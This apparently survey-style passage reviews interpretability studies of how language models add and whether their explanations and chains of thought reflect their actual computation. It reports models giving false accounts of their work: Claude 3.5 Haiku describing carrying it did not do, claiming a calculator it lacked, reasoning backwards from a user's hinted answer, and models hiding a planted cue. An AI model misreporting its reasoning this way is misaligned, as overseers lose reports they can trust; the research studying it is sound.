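Most of this research uses bare sums, whereas people often put arithmetic into words. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using the base versions, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. They identified the most important neurons for each format and kept those that appeared in all three lists.

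In the 8-billion-parameter model, between 100 and 500 shared neurons per layer recovered nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction, with attention and the earlier layers left intact. Removing the shared neurons lowered performance far more than removing random ones. The researchers also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. Copying about 50 shared neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

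Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same circuit in different states. The copying experiment is weaker evidence for this than the percentage suggests, because late neurons in the successful run already favour the right answer, and copying them may just transfer that answer. For addition, only 53.9 percent of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same categories of rule in all three formats, although the overlap between any two formats was high. Changing the wording therefore probably doesn't make these models add in a completely new way, but some neurons do appear to change roles.

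How a model adds may also depend on how good it is at arithmetic. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) compared GPT-NeoX-20B, which got 97 percent of small sums and 79 percent of larger ones right, with GPT-2 XL, which got 8 percent of the small sums and none of the larger ones right. They converted the vector at each layer into a prediction, as though that layer were the last. In GPT-NeoX-20B, attention brought in the numbers and the MLPs worked towards the result. On larger sums, a reasonable approximation appeared around layer 28 and the correct answer only from about layer 35. GPT-2 XL showed no such division of labour. The two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show that this division makes good arithmetic possible.

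### How much the mechanisms vary

The bag of heuristics and the rotation account conflict even for the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't explain the whole dispute. Nikankin and colleagues find no single algorithm and regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons with waves of the same periods as the helix, and the fitted inputs gave about 75 percent of the performance of the real ones. A neuron's response to sums ending in 5 could be the peak of a wave with period 10, and another neuron's response to a range of sums could be the peak of a longer wave. The two groups may therefore be describing many of the same neurons. They still disagree about whether one operation or many partial rules produce the sum. Isolating the step that combines the neurons' contributions would settle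 this, but nobody has done so.

The digit circuits may overlap with the heuristics in a similar way. The digit-circuit paper includes a small study of individual neurons, which found one for even results in the ones group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. The estimates of size differ because they count different things. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 1.5 percent of the neurons in a layer were sufficient for the answer. The digit groups in Llama 3 8B included about 60 percent, but those neurons only had to be sensitive to a digit, which is a much easier condition to meet.

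A method like Haiku's is harder to reconcile with digit circuits. Suppose a model has a rough estimate of 578 and is given a new last digit of 2. A method like Haiku's would give 582, the nearest number ending in 2, whereas independent digit circuits would give 572. Baeumel and colleagues found more support for answers like 572, but they averaged over many pairs, including pairs for which both methods predict the same number. Separating out those pairs would make a useful test, which researchers could run on the models they already have.

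Most of the causal work uses base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and numbers that fit in one token, so the best-understood models are mostly not the ones people ask for explanations. Haiku appears to be the only large commercial model with a published causal account of how it adds, and little work covers models trained to reason at length before they answer.

The best evidence on variation comes from studies that applied one method to several models. Llama 3 8B and 70B looked alike in both the heuristics and the digit-circuit work, and OLMo 2 7B resembled them, but Gemma 2 9B, which writes single digits, did not. The clearest signs of a carry also come from networks that produce their answers digit by digit. On this limited evidence, how a model splits and writes numbers affects its method of addition more than its size does, and some networks compute a carry, though researchers have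 not yet found one in others.

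## Descriptions checked against circuits in tasks other than arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues also traced Claude 3.5 Haiku on tasks other than addition where its reply included a reason. Some of those reasons match the attribution graphs, even though the model's account of its addition was false.

### Four medical questions

One prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The user asks which one other symptom to check for. Haiku's two most likely suggestions were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. After suggesting visual disturbances, it justified this by saying that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that visual disturbances could mean the condition was becoming severe.

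Features that respond to the word "preeclampsia" were active before Haiku made its suggestion, although the word doesn't appear in the prompt. In the graph, features for the patient's condition feed the preeclampsia features, which feed features for other symptoms of preeclampsia, including the two that Haiku favoured. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical reading of this graph, mere parroting would have appeared as direct links from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances".

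When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the symptom features switched off and Haiku's top suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders. Features for those disorders had been active all along as an alternative diagnosis, so Haiku had moved to its next diagnosis rather than to an arbitrary symptom. The preeclampsia features drove the original answer, as the rationale implies.

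The rationale still leaves out the alternative diagnosis and the relative weight of the findings. It refers to the presentation as a whole, but in the graph pregnancy contributed by far the most, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings contributed weakly. It also describes the patient rather than Haiku, though readers will naturally take it as Haiku's reason for choosing that question. The rationale passes a test that requires only that the step it describes exists and affects the answer.

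As with Dallas and Texas, Haiku could have inferred this rationale from the question and its own answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* counts a description as introspective only if it causally depends on the state it describes, and nobody has tested whether this rationale does. Researchers could suppress the preeclampsia features while Haiku chooses a symptom, write "visual disturbances" into its reply, and then lift the suppression. If Haiku still gave preeclampsia as its reason, the text alone would be enough to produce the rationale.

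Lindsey and colleagues describe three more cases, for which they report graphs but no interventions. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, Haiku suggested asking about neck stiffness because it could indicate bleeding around the brain. In the graph, features for that kind of bleeding and for neurological symptoms in general push towards "neck". Features for meningitis symptoms are also active, although meningitis was not a likely diagnosis. For a patient with a fever, confusion and a stiff neck, Haiku suggested asking about a rash to help distinguish meningitis from other causes. The graph contains a path from neck stiffness to meningitis to "rash", which supports the part about meningitis, but Lindsey and colleagues describe nothing in it that corresponds to a comparison with other causes.

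The last patient is a 45-year-old man with fatigue, worsening shortness of breath and swollen ankles. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain and gave a rationale in numbered points. It wrote that the symptoms suggested heart failure, but that chest pain could indicate something more urgent, such as a heart attack, and would change how doctors approached the diagnosis.

The graph supports the first half of this explanation. Features for swollen ankles and shortness of breath feed the heart failure features, which help to produce "chest". Features for acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes heart attacks, also help, but they receive only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, and the graph doesn't show what else activates them. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether Haiku had weighed how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis, or whether the danger of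 a heart attack had influenced it at all. The rationale may be right about both, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the explanation about preeclampsia, and a doctor couldn't tell that from reading it.

### "I cannot find a definitive record"

Haiku also gives reasons when it declines to answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku apologised, said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure by that name, and added that it could not confidently name a sport without more information. The word "find" suggests that it had searched through records and found nothing.

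The graph for the start of the apology contains no search. The main group of features, which the researchers label "can't answer", responds to text in which an assistant questions a user's premise or says that it lacks information. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant switch this group on, so declining is Haiku's default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. Other features push Haiku to name a sport, but not strongly enough. A familiar name changes the outcome:

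conversation + unfamiliar name → "can't answer" features active → apology

conversation + familiar name → "known answer" features suppress "can't answer" → "Basketball"

To test the circuit, Lindsey and colleagues switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, and Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Michael Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But switching on the features for unfamiliar names didn't make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and the researchers generally had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get an interesting effect. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

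Haiku's statement that it could not *confidently* name a sport fits this circuit fairly well. Its statement that it could not find a record is roughly right if it only means that the name was unfamiliar, but wrong if it means that Haiku searched for one. The graph covers only the start of the apology, so it doesn't show why Haiku produced those words.

A familiar name can also suppress the refusal when Haiku doesn't have the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline. When asked about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, Haiku declined and said it had no reliable information about a specific paper of his. That is a fair description of what it lacked, but it lacked the same information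 about Karpathy and answered anyway. The difference was that Karpathy's name was more familiar, which Haiku didn't mention in its reply about Batson.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features for known and unknown entities in Google's Gemma 2 models, and similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B. One feature for unknown entities is active on "Michael Joordan" and on the non-existent film "20 Angry Men". Strengthening this feature in Gemma 2 2B made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also a question about a well-known basketball player. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers counted as refusals some replies in which the model says it has no access to real-time information, which cannot be the real reason when an experimenter caused the refusal by strengthening a feature.

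Other models may not decline by default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of each question, before the model had written anything, they calculated

margin = score of the best token for starting an answer − score of the best token for declining

and divided this margin into the contributions of individual attention heads and MLPs. Contributions towards answering built up over roughly the first 80 percent of the layers. The contributions towards declining mostly came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision, so that on average the margin still favoured answering for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. These were questions with no definite answer or with necessary information missing, not questions about obscure people, so the result doesn't contradict the one for Haiku. But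 "I decline unless I recognise the name" would be a poor description of these ten models.

Detecting a fake name also doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that perfectly separates fake entities from real ones but pushes the output towards making something up. An apology that reasonably describes one model could therefore be false of another.

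### Choosing between a document and memory

Researchers can also check a stated reason against a regularity in the model's behaviour, without tracing a circuit. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 444 conflicts between a fact learned in training and a document in the prompt. For example, a model may have learned that Gus Trikonis directed the film *Supercock*, while the document names David Nutter as the director. Each conflict followed a turn containing the model's own earlier answer. All five models were less likely to follow the document when the fact's subject had more Wikipedia page views, which serve as an estimate of how often the fact appeared in training. Llama 4 Maverick followed the document for 84.6 percent of the most obscure third of the facts and 53.8 percent of the most famous third.

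*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), by the same researcher, tests whether models' written reasons reflect this influence. In most earlier tests, researchers planted a hint and checked whether the model mentioned it, which gives only a yes-or-no result. How well a model knows a fact, however, varies by degree and comes from the model's training.

The study used 200 questions, half about very famous subjects and half about very obscure ones. The eight model versions tested were GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, two DeepSeek models, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without extended thinking. The study gave each model every question in three situations: after its own answer, with instructions to use only the document, and with instructions to use its own knowledge. The model wrote out its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered, so the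 reasons are chains of thought rather than post-hoc explanations.

In 71 cases, a model followed the document in one of these situations but rejected it in another, even though the obscure question was the same. Jeripity Venkata scored how similar the two pieces of reasoning were, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the answer stayed the same and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions. For example, Claude partly accepted a claim that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician in one situation and rejected it in another, but both times it mentioned his astronomy, his comet and his guitar teaching. Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of the reasoning states what the model knows and changes little with the answer it chooses.

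This is weaker evidence that the model's stated reasons were false than it may seem. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which a model would use to state which source it was following. The instructions also differed between the two situations and may have caused the change of answer. A model that reported its reasons accurately could have given the same facts both times and then said that it was following different instructions.

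The confidence ratings were slightly informative. On obscure questions, models gave somewhat higher ratings when they had known the fact beforehand, though this accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation. Models also tended to follow the document more when their ratings were lower. With all the situations pooled, this held for six of the eight versions but for neither version of Claude. Jeripity Venkata attributes the exception to Claude often following documents confidently when told to rely on its own knowledge. But Claude's ratings predicted its decisions well on a subset of questions that included that situation, so the explanation doesn't quite fit.

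The clearest false reasons came when models followed the document but claimed to have known the answer independently. An automatic detector flagged 15.2 percent of such answers from Llama and between 3.6 and 6.2 percent from the others, though about 40 percent of its flags were wrong. In one confirmed case, the document placed The Hague in Douglas County, and Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, though no such village exists.

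The study has other limits. Page views measure how famous a subject is, not whether the model knows a particular fact about it. Some versions contributed very few reversals, and DeepSeek R1 contributed only three. Above all, Jeripity Venkata didn't look inside the models, so the "mechanism" is a statistical pattern over many questions and can't show why a model gave a particular answer. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports the kind of experiment that could. The researchers swapped activation values between prompts that present the same false claim with high or low authority, to test whether those activations affect which source the model follows. Also asking the model for its reasons would allow a proper comparison between its explanation and its computation.

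### What the agreeing cases have in common

Two other lines of research find some agreement, but neither compares a description with a traced circuit. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, discusses an experiment in which models' statements of how heavily they had weighted different attributes when making choices correlated with the weights that predicted those choices, at 0.54 and 0.50. But these weights are stable tendencies over many choices, and a model could know its tendencies without access to any individual forward pass. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) uses activation patching to test whether an answer and its explanation have similar causes inside the model, and finds more similarity in models that have had alignment training. But an explanation could have the same causes as the answer and still describe the wrong method.

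The remaining cases are the medical ones and a few others from the same paper, such as a square-root calculation in which the written steps match the traced ones. In all of them, the model seems to have used an intermediate step that people also mention when they explain the answer. Medical texts connect preeclampsia with visual disturbances, so a model trained on them could learn both to make the connection and to cite it. Texts about addition describe carrying, but Haiku learned to add in another way. Its descriptions may therefore be accurate when its computation resembles what people write. This would explain the results so far without any introspection, but there are too few cases to test it.

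The four medical cases are also too few to show how often descriptions match. Only the preeclampsia rationale has support from an intervention. All four involve one model and textbook symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues selected them from the minority of prompts on which their method worked. To estimate how often descriptions match, researchers would have to choose the prompts and record the explanations before tracing any circuits. They would also need cases in which the answer doesn't reveal the reason, such as neck stiffness, which can indicate either bleeding around the brain or meningitis. If researchers changed which diagnosis led Haiku to suggest neck stiffness, and the stated reason changed accordingly, Haiku would be reporting something it could not have inferred from the words alone.

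## What happens inside a model when it is asked how it got an answer

To find out whether a post-hoc explanation draws on more than the words of the conversation, researchers need to control a cause of the answer and test whether it affects the forward passes that produce the explanation.

### A cue that the explanations leave out

Eftekharizadeh created such a cause by adding one false sentence to multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The sentence was "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", and X was always a wrong option. Each model answered every question with and without this cue, since it would sometimes have chosen X anyway:

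effect of the cue = share of X answers with the cue − share of X answers without it

The model then had to continue the line "Why did you choose (X)? Because", and Eftekharizadeh counted how often the continuation attributed the answer to the expert. These are the results for 2,116 questions:

| Model | Effect of the cue | Explanations that credit the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
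| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

Qwen3-8B's higher rate comes partly from questions on which it had not followed the cue. On those questions, the experimenter still wrote X as the model's answer and asked why it had chosen X. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7 percent of these cases, apparently to disagree, but in only 3.1 percent of cases where it had followed the cue.

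Further searches of the 8,464 explanations found only eight mentions that the original count had missed. Seven of the eight hit the 48-token limit just before naming the expert. The count would miss a model that argued for the option first and brought up the expert after that limit, so longer explanations might mention the cue more often.

The models could have mentioned the expert without any introspection, because the sentence was still in the prompt and anyone who read it could guess its influence. They nearly always left the expert out, so their explanations were at least incomplete. But the omission doesn't show whether the sentence affected the explanations, since it may have influenced their wording without being mentioned.

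### Looking for the cue inside the model

To separate these possibilities, Eftekharizadeh kept X as the answer in the conversation and changed which wrong option the expert recommended. This changes the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation. If the explanation draws on an internal record of the cue, changing that record should shift the prediction in the same direction. Eftekharizadeh looked for three kinds of evidence and compared each with a control that could produce the same result without any information about which option the cue named.

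Attribution tests whether a few components account for most of the cue's effect. They did for the answer in an earlier experiment with a more explicit cue, where 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components recovered 91 percent of the effect, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kind from the same layers. For the explanation, this ratio was at first 2.42. But some components matter for any fluent text and would score highly whatever the cue was, so Eftekharizadeh required a ratio of at least 2 on a separate set of questions and an effect at least twice as large as its spread. The ratio was 1.85 and the effect was 0.57 times its spread, so neither requirement was met.

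Transport means copying activations from the pass that produced the answer into the pass that begins the explanation. This moved the prediction by 0.194, where 1 is the change that a different cue would cause. It looks as if a record of the cue had travelled from one pass to the other. But activations from a run with a different cue moved the prediction by 0.189. Splitting the two effects into a shared and a cue-specific part gives

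shared part = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 ≈ 0.19

cue-specific part = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 ≈ −0.003

Almost all of the movement would have occurred whichever option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh traced this movement to activations that had ended up at the wrong token positions. After the positions were corrected, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to 0.022). A sham cue recommending a nonexistent option Z produced a shared effect ten times as large as in the corrected experiment, and again no detectable cue-specific effect.

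Both tests ended at the development stage, so the main evidence comes from the third, which looks for a recoverable representation of the cue. Here the activations for a question are treated as the sum of one part that depends on the question and another that depends on the option the expert named. Subtracting the activations for two versions of the same question cancels the first part:

difference = part for the new option − part for the original option + noise

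Combining many such differences gives a direction for each pair of options. On questions not used to fit them, these directions accounted for 94 to 97 percent of the differences, so the activations contain information about which option the cue named. To test whether the explanation uses this information, Eftekharizadeh edited the activations at the last token before the answer. One edit removed the component along the direction, and another replaced it with the component from the run with the other cue.

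The study compared these edits with two controls. One was a random direction with the same statistical spread as real activations. The other was fitted by the same procedure to the same activations, but with the option labels scrambled, so it contained no information about which option the expert named but kept anything else the procedure tends to pick up. To pass, the real direction had to have a detectable effect, and a control had to reproduce less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of the uncertainty.

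In Qwen3-1.7B the real direction had no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B it had a detectable effect, about 0.01 percent of the change that a different cue would cause. Erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B produced the largest effect, 0.28 percent. This was clearly larger than the effect of the random direction in all three repetitions, so a researcher who had used only that control could have reported that the explanation draws on the cue. But the scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect with edits of about the same size.

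The scrambled control isn't perfect, because scrambling also changes which pairs of options appear together in the fitting data. The real direction still did somewhat better than the scrambled one, and the difference was detectable in two of the three repetitions. A small cue-specific effect may therefore exist in Llama-3.2-3B, but most of the apparent effect had another source.

### One qualified pass

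Eftekharizadeh later ran the same test on Llama-3.2-1B, which passed. Replacing the cue's component shifted the prediction by about 0.05 percent of the natural change, and the scrambled direction produced only 16 to 23 percent of that shift. But the real edit was about three times as large as the scrambled one and twelve times as large as the random one. Edits along directions of equal length can differ in size because more of the activation may lie along one direction than the other.

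If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, an equally large scrambled edit would have reproduced very roughly 40 to 65 percent of the effect, which is too close to the limit to be conclusive. Eftekharizadeh did not adjust for this, but reports both the pass and the imbalance. In all four models, an effect could also reflect the expert's disagreement rather than which option the expert recommended, because an expert who recommends a different option also stops agreeing with the answer the model has to explain.

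Llama-3.2-1B also illustrates why recovering information from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model uses it. The cue influenced this model's answers less than half as much as those of Llama-3.2-3B, but the option the cue named was almost equally easy to recover from both models.

The study leaves open whether the three main models have such access. The edits covered only one direction at one token position in layer 2 or 3, where activations still closely reflect the words of the prompt. While explaining their answers, the models could have attended directly to the expert's sentence, which an edit at the end of the question would not prevent, or used the cue in a form that no single direction captures. The study also relies on a planted sentence, and the influence of a bias from training may be spread much more widely through the model.

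### Structure shared by deciding and reporting

Researchers can avoid having to find a particular piece of information by asking whether the same parts of a model produce both its decisions and its reports about them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, built models for which they knew the correct report in advance. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Each character had five random preferences, for example about noise and price, and the value of an option was

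value = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

where each p is the weight of an attribute and each x is the option's score on it. The training examples contained only choices between A and B, never the weights. Because the weights were random, common sense couldn't supply them.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, and they compared its reports with weights estimated from its choices. After 1,000 training steps, the correlation between its choices and the intended preferences was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, even though the model had not been trained on reports.

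The correlation shows only that the later reports were accurate, though Atkinson and colleagues call them faithful. An accurate report could come from a separate mechanism that happened to learn the same weights. Atkinson and colleagues reserve the word *introspection* for reports that are both accurate and *grounded*, meaning they arise from the process they describe.

The researchers had trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, in every layer of an otherwise frozen model. When they removed the adapter layer by layer, they found that the learned preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier in the version that reported them accurately than in the version that did not. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if the preference becomes available early enough for existing mechanisms to put it into words. Results from the smaller Qwen3-14B fit this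 idea. It reported its preferences poorly when the researchers trained the adapter in all 40 layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

To compare deciding with reporting, the researchers started from the early and late versions and added a small second adapter for one new character. This gave 32 matched pairs of models that chose equally well but differed greatly in the accuracy of their reports. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the second adapter contributed to choices and, separately, to reports. They calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean that both tasks relied on the same parts in the same proportions. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in those with inaccurate reports.

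These scores only approximate the effects of interventions, so the researchers also intervened. They kept the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the others, and tested the model on the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

This is good evidence that choices and reports shared more machinery in the accurate models. It is less clear that the measure detects accuracy. All the accurate models in these pairs started from the late version and all the inaccurate ones from the early version, so some of the difference could come from the longer training. The two groups' similarity scores also overlapped considerably. Atkinson and colleagues regard a high score as evidence that a report is faithful, but a low score as only weak evidence against it. They suggest that an accurate model with a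 low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't depend on the process they describe.

The reports also concern stable preferences, not the steps a model took to reach a particular answer. A model could store how much a character cares about noise, and use that both to choose between two washing machines and to report the preference, without having any record of how it compared them. For a sum, the corresponding test would compare the components that produce the answer 95 with those that produce the model's explanation of how it got that answer. Some overlap would be likely even if the explanation were false, because both involve the same numbers.

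### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces the *Jacobian lens*, a tool for finding the parts of a model's activity that it can put into words. The lens estimates which words an activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across many texts.

Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and let h_final,t′ be the residual stream after the last layer at the same token or a later one. A small change in the first causes a change in the second, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes how. The researchers average this matrix over token positions and 1,000 texts:

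J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, tokens t and tokens t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by the average matrix and then convert the result into words in the way the model does after its last layer:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the vector, W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of tokens.

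Averaging separates what an activation could make a model say from the activation's effect in one particular sentence. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" without writing "spider", but the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". Similar swaps on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step produced the predicted answer in 70 percent of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54 percent for Haiku 4.5.

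Each token has its own lens direction at each layer, and typically only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. The *J-space* is the set of activations that are sums of a small number of these directions with positive weights. It accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations at any layer.

### What a model can put into words

That small share seems to strongly influence what the models report. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The lens listed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer, and swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" in the activations made the model report rugby. By itself this is unsurprising, since the researchers had defined the lens by its effect on words.

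A stricter experiment took a full representation of each concept, obtained without the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part contained only 6 to 7 percent of the variation. Yet replacing it with another concept's inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when the outside part was replaced at the same strength. The outside part's effect disappeared when the researchers also prevented it from affecting the relevant J-space directions later in the model. This suggests that a concept has to enter the J-space before the model can name it.

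Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on the J-space. In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then reported that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into it. Some representation of Spanish was therefore still guiding its writing while it reported French.

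The model can also use the same information without it appearing in the J-space. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the line in about the right place, even though the lens listed no numbers and changing any count in the J-space had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer to "65".

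The question a model is asked can change what information it makes available for report. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues put one of two questions before the same passage. When the model was asked for the next word, it chose an adjective, but the lens didn't list "adjective". When it was asked for the part of speech, the lens listed "adjective" while the model was still reading. A user asks "How did you get that?" only after the model has answered, so the model may have to recompute the information, and its account could describe a different method from the one it used.

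Models also don't always express what the J-space contains. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 choices without an obviously correct answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap, and found cases where it clearly preferred one option. They then began its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option. When they began its reply with a factual error or with a position that obviously didn't fit the person described, the model argued for it only 3 percent of the time. A model can therefore justify a choice it didn't make without any sign of this in the text. In the cue experiment, a model that had resisted the expert was also asked to justify a choice it hadn't made.

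Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the *global workspace*, from the neuroscience theory that information becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They claim only that language models share some of the workspace's functions, and take no position on subjective experience. They consider the lens an approximation. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together with no indication of what has eight legs. Some lists make no sense to a human reader. The lens shows almost nothing in roughly the first third of the layers, which could be due to the model itself or to a failure of the lens. The researchers have no rule for predicting which tasks will depend on the J-space.

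### A hypothesis about addition

This might also explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had estimated the sum and looked up the last digit. The estimate and the lookup might run outside the J-space, leaving the model to describe its method from the answer and what it had read about addition. The main J-space experiments don't test this, because they use later Claude models and don't examine the separate pathways within a single addition.

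The closest example is the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Opus 4.5 answers correctly with 49. 21 reaches the top of the lens's list about 71 percent of the way through the model, 42 at about 79 percent, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these numbers affect the calculation at about the same depths. This shows that intermediate results can enter the J-space, but not whether the model's method for getting from 4 and 17 to 21 does too.

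Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that required the model to use them, for example to name a country's capital. The swap worked least reliably for number words, which were also only weakly present in the J-space. The model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere, which would fit the hypothesis, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match the lens directions for number words.

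Researchers could test the hypothesis on a model whose addition they have already traced. If the estimate enters the J-space, numbers around 92 should appear in the lens before 95 does. This is plausible, because when Sonnet 4.5 silently counted the characters in a line of 40, the lens listed "forty" together with 39, 41 and 43. They could then strengthen the estimate in the J-space, ask the model how it had found the sum, and see whether it mentioned estimating. The last-digit pathway would be harder to test because no single token means "the sum ends in 5", so the lens could miss it even if the model were able to report it.

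## Whether written reasoning steps produce the answer

Unlike an explanation written after the answer, a chain of thought can help produce it, but it can still mislead in two ways. The text may misrepresent how the model obtained a step, or the model may ignore the step when it answers. One can happen without the other. For example, a model could make up a number and then calculate with it.

### Three chains of thought in Claude 3.5 Haiku

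Lindsey and colleagues traced three chains of thought in which Haiku needed an intermediate value to finish. In one, it needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed Haiku computing the square root of 64, which gives the 8 in 0.8, so the written step matched the computation.

In the other two, Haiku needed cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph contains no sign of a calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku guessed, which they call "bullshitting". They can't rule out a computation that their method missed. For example, Haiku could have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

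In the last chain, the user mentioned having worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The problem required Haiku to multiply the cosine by 5, and Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the user's answer:

as written: cos(23423) = 0.8 → 0.8 × 5 = 4

as traced: the user's 4 → 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 → "cos(23423) = 0.8"

This isn't apparent from the value alone. If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place.

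Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing the features for the user's 4, for the 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. Suppressing the features that link 4/5 to 0.8, or those that promote saying 8, made a response beginning with 8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer in the cosine problem, Haiku's written reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. When they did the same in the square-root problem, Haiku did some second-guessing but always computed the root of 64 as 8 and finished with the correct answer.

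Changing the hint is the more persuasive test because it doesn't depend on anyone's labels for the features and it separates the two chains clearly. The claim that Haiku guessed in the calculator case has less support, since the researchers report no interventions on it. They also call the examples somewhat artificial and say they began with a clear guess about what they would find. Their graphs can't show why Haiku used the hint at all, because the method doesn't explain attention.

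These experiments show where the 0.8 came from, but not whether Haiku used it to reach the 4. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a sceptical review by Barez, Wu and colleagues, says that in this example the intermediate text had little causal effect on the final answer, but Lindsey and colleagues report no measurement of that effect. Haiku may well have multiplied the 0.8 it had written by 5. Someone could check by changing the written 0.8 to 0.6. An answer of 3 would suggest that Haiku calculated with the written value, and an answer of 4 would suggest that it used the hint again.

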